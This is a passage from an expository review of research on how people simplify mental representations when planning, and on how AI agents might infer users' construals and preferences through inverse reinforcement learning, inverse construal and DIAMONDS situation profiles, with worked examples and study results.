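The original theory lets a person include or leave out each obstacle separately, but visual attention is less precise than that. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses two of the earlier maze experiments and adds a new one with 35 people. Participants had to keep looking at the centre of the screen while planning, and an eye tracker checked this, so that eye movements could not explain the results.

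Attention to one obstacle spread to its neighbours. When participants were aware of an obstacle, they tended to be more aware of the two nearest to it and less aware of the farthest ones, even after the researchers allowed for what the theory predicted. Participants also matched the theory's predictions more closely when the relevant obstacles were mostly in one half of the maze, either left or right.

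The researchers built this into a "spotlight" version of the theory, which averages each obstacle's predicted probability with those of its neighbours within three squares. For example, if an irrelevant obstacle has a probability of 0.1 and its two neighbours have 0.9 and 0.8, a simple average raises it to 0.6. The spotlight version predicted awareness better in all three experiments, but in the new experiment the improvement came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides.

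Participants also differed in fairly stable ways. Some concentrated on one half of a maze even when relevant obstacles lay in both halves. The strength of a person's tendency to do this in such mazes correlated at 0.88 with its strength in the other mazes. Giving each person their own spotlight width further improved the predictions, although the researchers advise caution because they had limited data on each participant. An agent could in principle learn such a habit, but a person's tendency to look at one side of a maze may have little to do with what they notice in an email.

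One reviewer, whose criticisms eLife published with the article, objected to the reliance on people's own reports of awareness and saw no evidence that noticing irrelevant obstacles made anyone's plan worse. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that awareness and memory had correlated closely (0.86) in the earlier experiments. They also found that participants were faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the original theory's predictions. They suspect this is partly because mazes with the relevant obstacles on one side are easier, which the theory does not take into account. Participants also solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds and close to the shortest route, so a poor construal could not have made performance much worse.

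Another reviewer found the spotlight version psychologically implausible because it implies that people first form the ideal construal and then blur it. The researchers agreed that this was an important point and suggested that attention may instead narrow the possible construals early, but they have not built a model of that. They also accepted that nobody has shown whether their results hold for other kinds of planning. The reviewers were largely satisfied with the revised article.

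### Building a construal while planning

Choosing a construal by its value is paradoxical. To find U(plan(c)), someone has to test the plan in the full task, which requires the full representation that the construal was meant to avoid. Finding the best construal would therefore take more work than including everything. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem and proposes a way around it. Ho's team had not claimed that people do this calculation, and left open how people find good construals.

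In the just-in-time model, a person starts with only a few things in mind, such as the dot, the goal and the fixed walls of the maze. They imagine following a route and check each step against the maze in front of them. If an obstacle is in the way, they add it to their construal and look for a new route. They may forget obstacles they haven't needed for a while. The construal is whatever they have in mind at the end, so they never have to compare one complete construal with another.

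The plan a person imagines affects which details they are likely to notice. A driver who imagines pulling out will look at the passing lane and see the car there, but a driver content to stay behind the slower car may never think about that lane. Under value-guided construal, an agent could in principle use the task and the user's goals to infer what the user noticed. If the just-in-time model is right, the agent may also need to know which plan the user imagined first.

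Chen and colleagues tested the just-in-time and value-guided construal models on the data from the original maze experiments. The models' correlations with recall in the critical mazes were similar, at 0.95 for just-in-time and 0.93 for value-guided construal. The just-in-time model had a larger advantage in predicting which hidden obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one set of mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other. It also represented fewer objects on average in simulations with 40 random mazes.

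The sharpest comparison comes from a different task, in which people predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through an array of bumpers. The ball would hit some bumpers that had no effect on which bucket it landed in. Other bumpers had a large effect, but the ball hit them in only about half of the simulated falls. Value-guided construal predicts that people will ignore the first kind and represent the second kind more strongly. People instead remembered the bumpers that had no effect better. Their memories correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at −0.65 with those of value-guided construal.

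This counts against the idea that people represent only what affects the outcome, though participants in the ball task were predicting an event rather than planning actions. Both tasks were also simple, with a still picture, one object to follow and a few relevant obstacles. Chen and colleagues expect that people combine the two methods in familiar situations. Someone crossing their home town, for example, may start with a few landmarks remembered from earlier trips and add other details along the way.

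## Inferring what someone noticed and what they wanted

Value-guided construal starts from what a person wants and predicts what they will notice and do. An AI agent usually has to reason in the opposite direction, from a record of what its user did to what the user wanted and how they saw the situation at the time.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A chess program, for example, gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Most everyday tasks, such as scrambling an egg, have no such score. Inverse reinforcement learning observes behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and show that economists had independently arrived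 at much the same mathematics.

The method treats the person's task as a Markov decision process with unknown rewards. The observer proposes a reward function, works out how someone with those rewards would behave, compares this with what the person did, and adjusts the proposal. Since people are not perfectly consistent, most versions assume only that better actions are more likely. If Q(a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a, the probability of choosing a is proportional to

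exp(Q(a)/σ)

where a larger σ means more random choices. With σ = 1, someone who values one of two cafés 3 points above the other chooses it about 95% of the time.

Unlike a record of past behaviour, a reward function can also predict choices in situations that the observer has never seen. Rawat and Rust report that one version, applied to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes set aside for testing. The largest published use they know of estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how people trade distance against traffic, hills and scenery. This work improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

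To interpret a choice, the observer also needs to know what the person expected to happen. Suppose the man at the bus stop walks because he wrongly believes that buses are rare, when waiting would have been 10 minutes quicker on average. An observer who assumes the man knows how often buses come may conclude that he gave up those 10 minutes because he enjoys walking. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns more generally that when a model leaves out something that affects behaviour, the learned reward can end up including the person's beliefs and constraints.

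### The bakery and the fast-food restaurant

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give an example in which this error reverses the inferred preference. Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant, where she would have to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She could cut through the ones that are unlocked, but she doesn't realise this, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the unlocked buildings will conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

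Rane and colleagues propose inferring her preferences and her construal together, which they call inverse construal. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, in its Bayesian form, calculates

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

Here R is a possible reward function, ζ is the observed behaviour, and P(R) is how likely the observer thought R was beforehand. Inverse construal adds T̃, the transitions as the person represents them:

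P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose an observer watches Alice take three walks. The first two end at the fast-food restaurant. On the third, the courtyard gate is open, so anyone can see a way in, and she goes to the bakery. Assume that, with probability 0.95, Alice makes the choice expected from her preferences and knowledge, and that the observer starts with no opinion about which place she prefers.

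An observer who assumes the walker knows all the routes expects a bakery lover to go to the bakery every time. The probability of the three walks is then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.0024. For someone who prefers fast food, it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.0451. The observer therefore gives a preference for fast food a probability of 0.0451/(0.0451 + 0.0024), or 95%.

An observer who allows for ignorance has four possibilities to compare, and here they all start out equally likely:

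| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of the three walks | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.0024 | 0.25% |
| Bakery | No | 0.8574 | 90.25% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.0451 | 4.75% |
| Fast food | No | 0.0451 | 4.75% |

This observer gives the bakery 90.5%. The same three walks have led to opposite conclusions.

Even with the 5% allowance for random choices, an observer who assumes full knowledge can't easily explain the visits to the fast-food restaurant. Each visit has to count as a separate slip, and two slips out of three are unlikely. Ignorance explains the visits better because it leads to the same choice every time the gate is closed.

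Most of the evidence for the bakery comes from the walk with the open gate. After the first two walks, the observer who allows for ignorance would have put the probability that Alice prefers the bakery at only about 33%, because a taste for fast food explains both walks whether or not she knows about the buildings. The result also depends on the starting assumption of an even chance that she is unaware of the unlocked buildings, which is fairly generous. If the observer had started with a chance below 5%, fast food would still be the more likely preference after all three walks.

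As long as the gate is closed and nobody tells Alice about the buildings, both observers will correctly predict that she goes to the fast-food restaurant tomorrow. They disagree when the situation changes. If her agent is ordering coffee for delivery, she doesn't need a route, and an agent that has inferred a taste for fast food will order from the wrong place. In a similar example from Rane and colleagues, a customer buys an expensive product without realising that a cheaper one is available. A recommender system that takes this as a preference for expensive items will keep suggesting them.

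### Simulations and a study of 100 people

Rane and colleagues tested their method on mazes made of blocks with notches, like those in the earlier research on rigid construals. A solid block represents a locked building, and a notch is a way through. Each simulated walker preferred either a pink or a yellow goal, and either understood notches or took every block to be solid. Each of the four kinds of walker crossed three mazes.

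The difficult case was a walker who preferred the pink goal but did not understand notches. This walker could reach the pink goal in only one maze and went to the yellow goal in the other two. A model that inferred only rewards identified yellow as the preferred goal, with high confidence. A model that inferred both rewards and construals correctly identified pink. When the walkers understood notches, the two models did about equally well.

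People make such inferences from an early age. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews experiments in which adults, children and infants consider what another person wants, how much effort an action takes and what that person can see. Rane and colleagues showed the simulated routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker realised they could walk through notches and whether they preferred the pink goal. In the difficult case, 70% of participants identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% to 99% in the other three cases.

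That 70% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but three in ten participants still made the same mistake as the reward-only model. The instructions also helped participants by explaining that each walker always picks their preferred goal if they think it is accessible, and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to notches. The study therefore shows that most people can account for inattention once they are told about it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

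Participants' answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's inferences and at 0.757 with the reward-only model's. Each correlation covers only four scenarios, so neither is a precise estimate. The reward-only model's correlation is fairly high because the model was right about three of the four walkers. The difficult case shows the difference between the models more clearly than the correlations do.

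The researchers also made the joint model's task easier by giving it the only two possible construals in advance. They acknowledge that such a hard-coded list would clearly not be enough in real settings, which have countless other features that a person might or might not notice.

### A bound on the loss

Rane and colleagues also use a theorem to estimate how much an observer could lose by ignoring construals. It comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which studies a program that learns from an expert whose actions have different effects from its own, such as a self-driving car that learns from a driver in another model of car. The theorem compares how well the program does with and without this mismatch:

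loss ≤ γ × Rmax × d / (1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward that comes one step later, and Rmax is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. The mismatch d is the largest total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities for any one action. For example, if the expert believes an action always works but it works only 90% of the time, the probabilities of success and failure are each off by 0.1, so d is 0.2.

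With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and d = 0.2, the bound is 18. Rewards between −1 and 1 give discounted totals between −10 and 10, so the loss could never exceed 20 anyway, and the bound rules out very little. For an unlocked door that someone believes is locked, d is 2 and the bound is 180, nine times the largest possible loss.

An upper bound also doesn't show that any loss will occur, but Viano and colleagues give an example in which one does. An expert takes the best available action, which leads to a good outcome 90% of the time and a bad one otherwise. In the program's own environment, the same action always leads to the good outcome. But the program learns to match how often the expert reached each outcome, so it chooses the bad one 10% of the time. With the numbers above, its loss is 1.8, a tenth of the bound.

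Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk of ignoring construals grows rapidly with the mismatch, the size of the rewards and the weight given to future rewards. Their upper bound on the loss does grow this way, but the actual loss may be much smaller. The mazes are better evidence that the problem is real, because the reward-only model produced wrong inferences in them.

### Estimating habits of attention

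People may also have general habits of attention, such as overlooking ice on the road. Banerjee and colleagues call the problem of estimating these habits from behaviour "attention-aware inverse planning". They start from the value of representation, VOR, and add a bias term H, so that the probability of a construal C is proportional to

exp(VOR(C) + H(C))

H multiplies the number of objects of each kind in the construal by a weight for that kind. A driver is more likely to notice ice if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. The observer looks for the weights that make the driver's actual routes most probable, considering every construal the driver might have had.

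Some biases are easier to detect than others. Suppose that noticing a traffic cone raises VOR by 1, while noticing a car in the passing lane raises it by 20. A driver without biases notices the cone 73% of the time and the car almost always. If the driver instead has a bias weight of −3 for both, the cone's advantage falls from 1 to −2, so the driver notices it only 12% of the time and hits more cones. The car's advantage falls from 20 to 17, so the driver still almost always notices it. An observer could therefore detect the bias against cones but would see almost no evidence of the bias against cars.

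Banerjee and colleagues found this pattern with 1,000 simulated drivers. Each had random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and drove 125 routes across 25 road layouts. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the drive, so the benefit of noticing parked cars often outweighed even a strong bias against noticing them. A clean driving record is therefore weak evidence that a driver has no tendency to overlook serious dangers.

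The researchers also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could imitate a driver with limited attention. They let it adjust an extra reward for driving on ice between cones, the randomness of the driver's choices and the discount factor. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second.

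Some reward function could still fit, because, as Rawat and Rust point out, an observer can always reproduce the observed probability of each action by using the logarithm of that probability as its reward. But such a reward only restates the behaviour, and it may predict badly when the environment changes. The comparison shows that a model of attention can succeed where a short list of plausible rewards fails.

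For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues took ten traffic scenes from a public dataset from the self-driving car company Waymo. They chose scenes where the driver had to deal with other vehicles, for example by yielding or merging onto a highway. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a simulated driver who could see only one of them at a time controlled the remaining car. The simulated drivers had biases about the position and movement of other vehicles, such as whether they were approaching. The method reliably recovered these biases for 215 simulated drivers and needed about 12 minutes of driving from each.

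The roads and traffic were real, but the behaviour the method had to explain was synthetic. The researchers generated it with the same kind of model they then used to interpret it, which gave the method a considerable advantage. They also assumed that the rewards were known and that each driver kept one construal for a whole drive. They list tests on human behaviour as an important next step.

### Different explanations for the same behaviour

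Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour may not determine their preferences. Rewards are generally not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data would settle their values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that many reward functions produce identical behaviour, even when the observer knows the transitions and the discount factor. For example, suppose Alice gains five points whenever she enters a park and loses them when she leaves. If we ignore discounting, these points do not change which route across town is best, so we cannot tell from her walks whether her rewards include them. Rawat and Rust add that reward functions that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another.

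Unknown construals make the problem worse. After Alice's first two walks, three of the four possibilities in the table explain her behaviour equally well. Watching her take the same walk another hundred times would not separate them.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The paper proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are.

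Alice's walks, for instance, fit the theory that she loves the bakery and doesn't know about the unlocked buildings. They also fit the theory that she wants nothing and walks by fixed routine, or that each step is what she wants at that moment. They even fit the theory that she hates everything she appears to like and plans so badly that she always ends up with it. More observation wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every state.

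Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The fixed-routine theory is about as simple as an explanation can be, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the rewards and the planner in a sensible explanation also adds almost no complexity. They conjecture, with informal arguments, that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones because a sensible explanation has to specify human biases in detail.

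The observer therefore needs assumptions that don't come from observation alone, about what people are likely to want and how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People often agree about one another's motives, so they presumably share many of these assumptions.

Inverse construal assumes that people plan sensibly given what they have noticed, so the table has no row for an Alice who hates the bakery but plans so badly that she ends up there. Excluding that case is reasonable, but the table also leaves out more ordinary explanations. Suppose Alice knows about the unlocked buildings and went to the fast-food restaurant twice to meet a friend. The observer would still be about 90% sure that she prefers the bakery and had overlooked the way in. The observer might be right about her preference but would be wrong about her construal.

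Human observers also seem to consider social explanations. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), 481 people in one study and 237 in another read stories about sharing food, such as a burrito from a food truck. A character might walk away, fetch a knife to divide the burrito, or bite straight into it. The relationship between the two characters changed what readers inferred about the desire for food and the physical effort of getting it, since someone may walk away from a stranger's burrito despite being very hungry.

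### Evidence that narrows the explanations

An observer who already knows what someone wants can infer what that person believes from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe research in which the researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game. They could then use the direction of the players' serves to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances.

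Knowing the value of one option in each situation can also be enough. For example, research on serial fiction assumes that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on, which provides a fixed point for estimating how much readers value the next episode.

Observing the same person in different environments helps too, as when the courtyard gate was open. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transitions can determine the rewards, apart from an added constant. The proof concerns people who plan well with known transitions, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

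The time someone takes to decide is another clue. Ho and Griffiths mention research in which people inferred others' preferences from both the choice and how long it took. If Alice stood outside the courtyard for a minute before going for fast food, this would suggest she had at least considered the bakery.

People can also act in ways that make their preferences easier to infer. In an experiment that Ho and Griffiths describe, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. One group simply did the task, while another also tried to show an observer which tiles to avoid. Inverse reinforcement learning produced better estimates of the rewards from the second group's routes. Most of what an agent sees in a mailbox or calendar is more like the first group's routes, because people rarely answer invitations with the aim of showing software what they prefer.

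An agent doesn't always have to choose one explanation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions remain possible when an observer is unsure how an AI system models the world, and the same approach could apply to a person. After Alice's first two walks, every likely explanation predicts that she will go for fast food again if the gate is closed. The explanations differ on what she would like delivered, so her agent should ask her before ordering a delivery. It would learn what to order by asking which coffee she prefers. Asking whether she knows about the unlocked buildings would also tell her about them, and her earlier walks would then be less useful for predicting where she goes next.

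## How a person categorises a situation

Inverse construal can recover what a person noticed, such as whether Alice knew about the unlocked buildings. But two people can notice the same things and still categorise the situation differently. Ana and her colleague know the same facts about the retirement dinner, but only Ana considers it an obligation.

The category matters because people attach expectations and preferences to kinds of events. Someone who sees an evening as a casual dinner expects to be able to cancel by text that afternoon, and compares it with other ways to relax. If they see the same evening as an obligation, they expect people to notice if they don't come, and think about what would be an acceptable excuse.

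### Categories made for a purpose

Many categories, such as birds or restaurants, are familiar and have names. In 1983 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou described another kind, ad hoc categories, which people put together to serve a goal. One of his examples is things to take out of a burning house. A child, a passport and a box of photographs have little in common on an ordinary day, but they belong together in a fire. The category also gives people a way to rank things, by how hard they are to replace and to carry, so they would leave a television behind even if it cost far more than the photographs.

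"Occasions I can't decently miss" is a category of this sort. For Ana, it includes her cousin's graduation lunch and the retirement dinner, but not the pizza evening with the same colleagues at the same restaurant.

Couples can also categorise the same situation differently. Rentzsch, Columbus and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity in Situation Perception Predicts Relationship Satisfaction*, imagine a couple, Ann and Ben, whose kitchen looks clean to Ann and dirty to Ben. Ben mops the floor alone and resents that Ann didn't help. They may have identical preferences, for a clean kitchen and an equal share of the chores, but Ann's preference for sharing chores has no effect here because she doesn't think the floor needs mopping.

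### Situation profiles and DIAMONDS

An agent can't store every category a person might invent, but psychologists have looked for a small set of qualities that can describe any situation. *Principles of Situation Research* (Rauthmann, Sherman and Funder, 2015) separates three kinds of information. Cues are the physical facts: who is there, which objects are around, what is happening, where and when. Characteristics are what the cues mean to someone, such as pleasant or threatening. Classes are groups of situations with similar cues or similar characteristics. The retirement dinner and the pizza evening are in the same class when grouped by cues, but in different classes when grouped by their characteristics for Ana.

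A situation profile lists how strongly each characteristic applies to a situation. The best-known set of characteristics comes from *The Situational Eight DIAMONDS* (Rauthmann, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues, 2014). The researchers started from the Riverside Situational Q-sort, a questionnaire of 89 phrases that might describe a situation, such as "Context is potentially anxiety-inducing". People in several countries used it to rate situations. The researchers then applied factor analysis, which finds groups of phrases whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. This produced eight dimensions, though they do not cover everything a situation can mean. Rauthmann and colleagues report that different raters substantially agreed on the dimensions, which were also related to the cues and predicted a wide range of behaviour.

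The name DIAMONDS comes from the initials of the dimensions, with the O taken from "pOsitivity". The table gives a question for each dimension and invented ratings of the retirement dinner by Ana and her agent, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally).

| Dimension | Question | Ana | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Does something need to be done? | 6 | 2 |
| Intellect | Does it call for deep thought? | 2 | 2 |
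| Adversity | Is someone under open threat? | 1 | 1 |
| Mating | Is it romantically or sexually charged? | 1 | 1 |
| Positivity | Is it pleasant? | 5 | 6 |
| Negativity | Do bad things spoil it? | 2 | 1 |
| Deception | Is someone being deceitful? | 1 | 1 |
| Sociality | Can people socialise and form relationships? | 6 | 6 |

Researchers often measure the similarity of two profiles by their correlation, which is 1 when the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between Ana's profile and the agent's is 0.77, because they agree that the dinner is sociable, pleasant and free of threats. It is high even though they differ by four points on Duty, the only dimension that matters for her decision.

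Duty may also be an imperfect measure of Ana's sense of obligation. The dimension's usual description includes a job to be done, attention to minor details and rational thinking, which fits a tax return better than a farewell dinner. She could reasonably rate the dinner 3 for Duty and still feel obliged to go.

Some evidence links profiles to what people do. Sherman (2011), in *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior*, asked students to describe four situations from their daily lives and how they behaved in each. The more similar a student's situations were, the more consistently the student reported behaving. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* cites research in which situations with similar characteristics produced similar behaviour, regardless of their cues.

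### How far raters agree

Researchers need several people to rate the same event to learn how much of a profile comes from the situation and how much from the person. Sherman's 205 participants, all undergraduates in California, came to the laboratory once a week and wrote on an index card what they had been doing at a set hour the day before, for example "Making dinner for me and my boyfriend". They then sorted 81 phrases from an earlier version of the questionnaire into nine piles, from least to most characteristic of the situation. Each pile had a fixed size, from three phrases at each extreme to 15 in the middle, so nobody could rate everything as highly characteristic.

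Four research assistants read each card and did the same sorting independently. Profiles from two assistants who had read the same card correlated at 0.49 on average, compared with 0.23 for two situations paired at random. The 0.49 is slightly inflated, because for about 50 of the 814 situations Sherman replaced a rating that agreed poorly with the others.

People who share an experience don't necessarily agree much more than the assistants did, though the assistants had only a sentence to go on. Rentzsch and colleagues asked both partners in 182 couples to rate an evening they had spent together. The partners could discuss which evening to describe but not their ratings. Their profiles on the 89 phrases correlated at 0.50. In a two-week diary with one question for each DIAMONDS dimension, the correlation was 0.72.

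Much of this agreement arises because most evenings with a partner are pleasant and involve no deceit, so two people describing different evenings would also produce similar profiles. When the researchers removed the average profile, the correlations fell to 0.29 and 0.44. Partners therefore agree to some extent about what was distinctive in an evening they shared, but disagree about much of it.

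### Do the differences reflect personality?

If personality explained these differences, an agent could give its user a questionnaire once and predict how that person would see new events. To test the link, Sherman used the average of the four assistants' ratings to represent the situation itself. Sherman then predicted each participant's own ratings from this average and counted the difference between the predicted and actual ratings as that person's unique construal. *Taking Situations Seriously* also treats a consensus, that of socially competent observers, as the "objective" nature of a situation.

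Sherman then correlated 100 personality descriptions with the 81 unique ratings, which gives 8,100 correlations for each weekly session. Between 477 and 502 of them were statistically significant, compared with about 405 expected by chance. The average size of a correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.059, compared with about 0.056 for unrelated measurements in a sample of about 200 people. A randomisation test showed that the excess was unlikely to be luck, but it is very small.

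Some individual correlations were larger and made sense. Participants who scored high on depression and neuroticism saw more criticism and more insults in their situations than the assistants did. Both correlations were 0.15, so these traits account for about 2% of the variation in those ratings. A tendency of that size might add up over hundreds of conversations, but it barely helps predict how one person will see one invitation.

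The unique ratings also reflect more than construal. An assistant who reads "Making dinner for me and my boyfriend" doesn't know whether the couple argued that morning, so some of the difference comes from missing information. Careless sorting is also counted as construal, and because participants sorted the phrases only once for each situation, the study can't distinguish a lasting view from a mistake. Such mistakes would make the links with personality look weaker than they are.

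Sherman's outside standard also guards against inventing a construal to fit the behaviour. For example, a psychologist might explain a player's fierce play by saying that the player sees the game as competitive, when the only evidence for this is the play itself.

### An agent that perceives, comprehends and projects

Kola, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents*, propose a design in which an agent works out a situation profile before it decides how to help. They point out that dinner with a friend and dinner with a prospective employer may look alike to a sensor, but the user will behave differently at each. Their three-level design adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's general model of situation awareness.

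1. **Perception.** The agent collects features of the situation, such as the setting, who initiated the meeting and whether the user will give or receive help. It also needs facts about the relationship, including the other person's role, how long the two have known each other and how close they are. Sensors can't supply most of these, so the agent asks the user about frequent contacts in advance.
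2. **Comprehension.** The agent turns the features into a situation profile, using either hand-written rules or machine learning.
3. **Projection.** From the profile, the agent predicts what the user is likely to do and which of the user's values the situation supports or threatens.

For the retirement dinner, the first level would record a restaurant, a former supervisor and an invitation from that supervisor. The second should produce a high rating for Duty, and the third a prediction that Ana will go. If the prediction is wrong, the agent can check each level for the mistake. It may have recorded the wrong guest, or misjudged what the invitation means to Ana.

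The design also lets the user correct the agent. In an example from Kola and colleagues, an agent that supports healthy living advises against going to a party because parties usually lead the user to smoke. The user replies that the venue is non-smoking, and the agent can remember this. The researchers leave open exactly how an agent should revise its knowledge after such a reply.

### Predicting which meetings matter

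Kola, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2021), in *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents*, tested whether the middle level helps an agent that manages a diary. They asked 278 people to name five people they knew and answer questions about each relationship. The participants then read about eight imaginary meetings with these people, such as a weekly meeting to get feedback on a project. They rated each meeting's priority from 1 to 7 and its eight DIAMONDS characteristics from 1 to 6.

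The researchers trained a model on 80% of the 2,224 meetings and tested it on the rest. When the model used participants' own DIAMONDS ratings of what a meeting meant to them, its predictions of priority were off by 0.98 points on average. An earlier model that used only features of the meeting and the relationship was off by 1.35.

A working agent wouldn't have those ratings, since few users would fill in eight scales for every appointment. The researchers therefore trained further models to predict the ratings from the features. These models were only modestly better than always guessing the average. For Duty, the typical error was 1.34 points instead of 1.55, and for Adversity and Deception the improvement was not significant. When the researchers fed the predicted ratings into the priority model, its error rose to 1.37, which eliminated the whole advantage.

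Kola and colleagues see promise in this result because 1.37 is not significantly worse than 1.35. But the comprehension step did not make the agent more accurate. One would expect this, because the predicted profile is calculated from the features and can't contain anything about the user's view that the features leave out. The participants' own ratings did contain such information. To get the benefit, an agent would need further evidence of how this particular user sees the meeting.

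Even the figure of 0.98 may overstate what such evidence would achieve, because the same person rated both the characteristics and the priority in the same survey. Someone who already thinks a meeting is important may rate it higher on Duty for that reason.

### Explaining a suggestion

A profile could still be useful for explaining the agent's advice. In a second study, Kola and colleagues showed people pairs of meetings in the diary of a fictional user, Alice, along with the agent's suggestion of which to attend. In one pair, Alice could exchange updates with a colleague or help another colleague with a task, and the agent suggested helping. One explanation for this suggestion used a feature (Alice is expected to give help), and another used a characteristic (the meeting involves more duty). A control group read irrelevant explanations, such as that it is spring.

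The first experiment had 100 participants, each of whom saw one kind of explanation. Participants agreed with the agent's suggestion in 73% of cases. Among those who agreed, about 70% of the people who read either of the serious explanations found it satisfying, complete and in line with how they would reason, with no significant difference between the two kinds. Those who disagreed mostly found the agent's arguments unconvincing.

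In the second experiment, 190 people compared the two explanations directly. When the meetings differed in duty, 57% found the explanation based on characteristics more satisfying, and 36% preferred the one based on features. When the meetings differed in negativity, 59% preferred the explanation based on features, and 27% the one based on characteristics. This may be because people dislike hearing that a meeting is likely to be stressful and would rather hear that Alice gets on better with the other person.

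The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and no participant judged advice about their own diary, so the study shows that such explanations sound reasonable but not that an agent can produce ones that fit its user. Participants may also approve of an explanation without sharing its view of the situation. Before seeing the explanations, they gave their own reasons for choosing a meeting. Of those who cited a feature or a characteristic, 43% later preferred the other kind of explanation. Of all the reasons given, 12% concerned timing, such as one meeting being harder to reschedule, and none of the eight dimensions covers timing.

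### DIAMONDS and language models

Kola and colleagues suggested that a next step would be to extract a situation's characteristics from a written description. *Situations in 140 Characters* had already used machine learning to score tweets on the eight dimensions. A current language model can do this with little more than instructions and a few examples.

Soni, Nilsson and colleagues (2026), in *Who We Are, Where We Are*, gave DeepSeek-R1 two worked examples per dimension and had it score social media posts from 1 to 9 on each. They then used the scores to predict human annotators' ratings of the writers' well-being. Predictions from the situation scores alone correlated with those ratings at 0.53. Predictions from estimates of the writer's traits and mental health, also drawn from the text, reached 0.63, and adding the situation scores gave 0.62. The situation scores therefore carried some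 information about well-being but did not improve predictions based on the other estimates. They are also the model's reading of each post, not the writer's own rating of the situation.

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) distinguishes ratings by the person who experienced an event from ratings by someone who reads about it. This difference matters for any claim that a language model understands how someone sees an event. GPT-4, tested as a reader, did about as well as human readers or slightly better. An agent with access to a user's mailbox is also a reader, but it has to act for the person who received the mail.

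Other work uses DIAMONDS to design tests. *HumanLLM* (2026) uses the eight dimensions to make its generated scenarios more varied. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 64 scenarios built around the dimensions, whose coverage two psychology researchers checked, and 11 invented characters, each with 1,000 written memories. A language model reads a scenario and some of a character's memories, then picks that character's response from four options. Without memories, the models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, but the best reached 64.9% with them. On a subset of 150 questions, psychology students scored 80.8% and the best model 64.0%.

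The DIAMONDS labels in this test are the experts' description of each scenario and are the same for all 11 characters. Peng and colleagues kept them the same so that differences between the responses would come from the characters. Some of those differences may come from how a character sees the event, as when one takes a remark as an insult and another as a joke. But the test scores only the chosen response, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model was wrong about what the character wanted or about what the character thought was happening.

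## What a person counts as costly, rude or risky

Two people can put an event in the same category and still judge it differently. Ana and a former colleague might both regard the retirement dinner as an obligation, but one might think missing it would be slightly awkward while the other might think it would be unforgivable.

A person's construal includes how costly, rude or risky they think something is. Their actions also depend on how much they mind that cost, rudeness or risk, which is closer to a preference. For example, someone who refuses to lend a friend money may think the friend is unlikely to repay it, or may think repayment is likely but hate even a small chance of losing the money.

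### Perceived risk and attitude to risk

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, separate the two with a risk-return model, an idea they take from finance:

willingness = a × (expected benefit) − b × (perceived risk) + c

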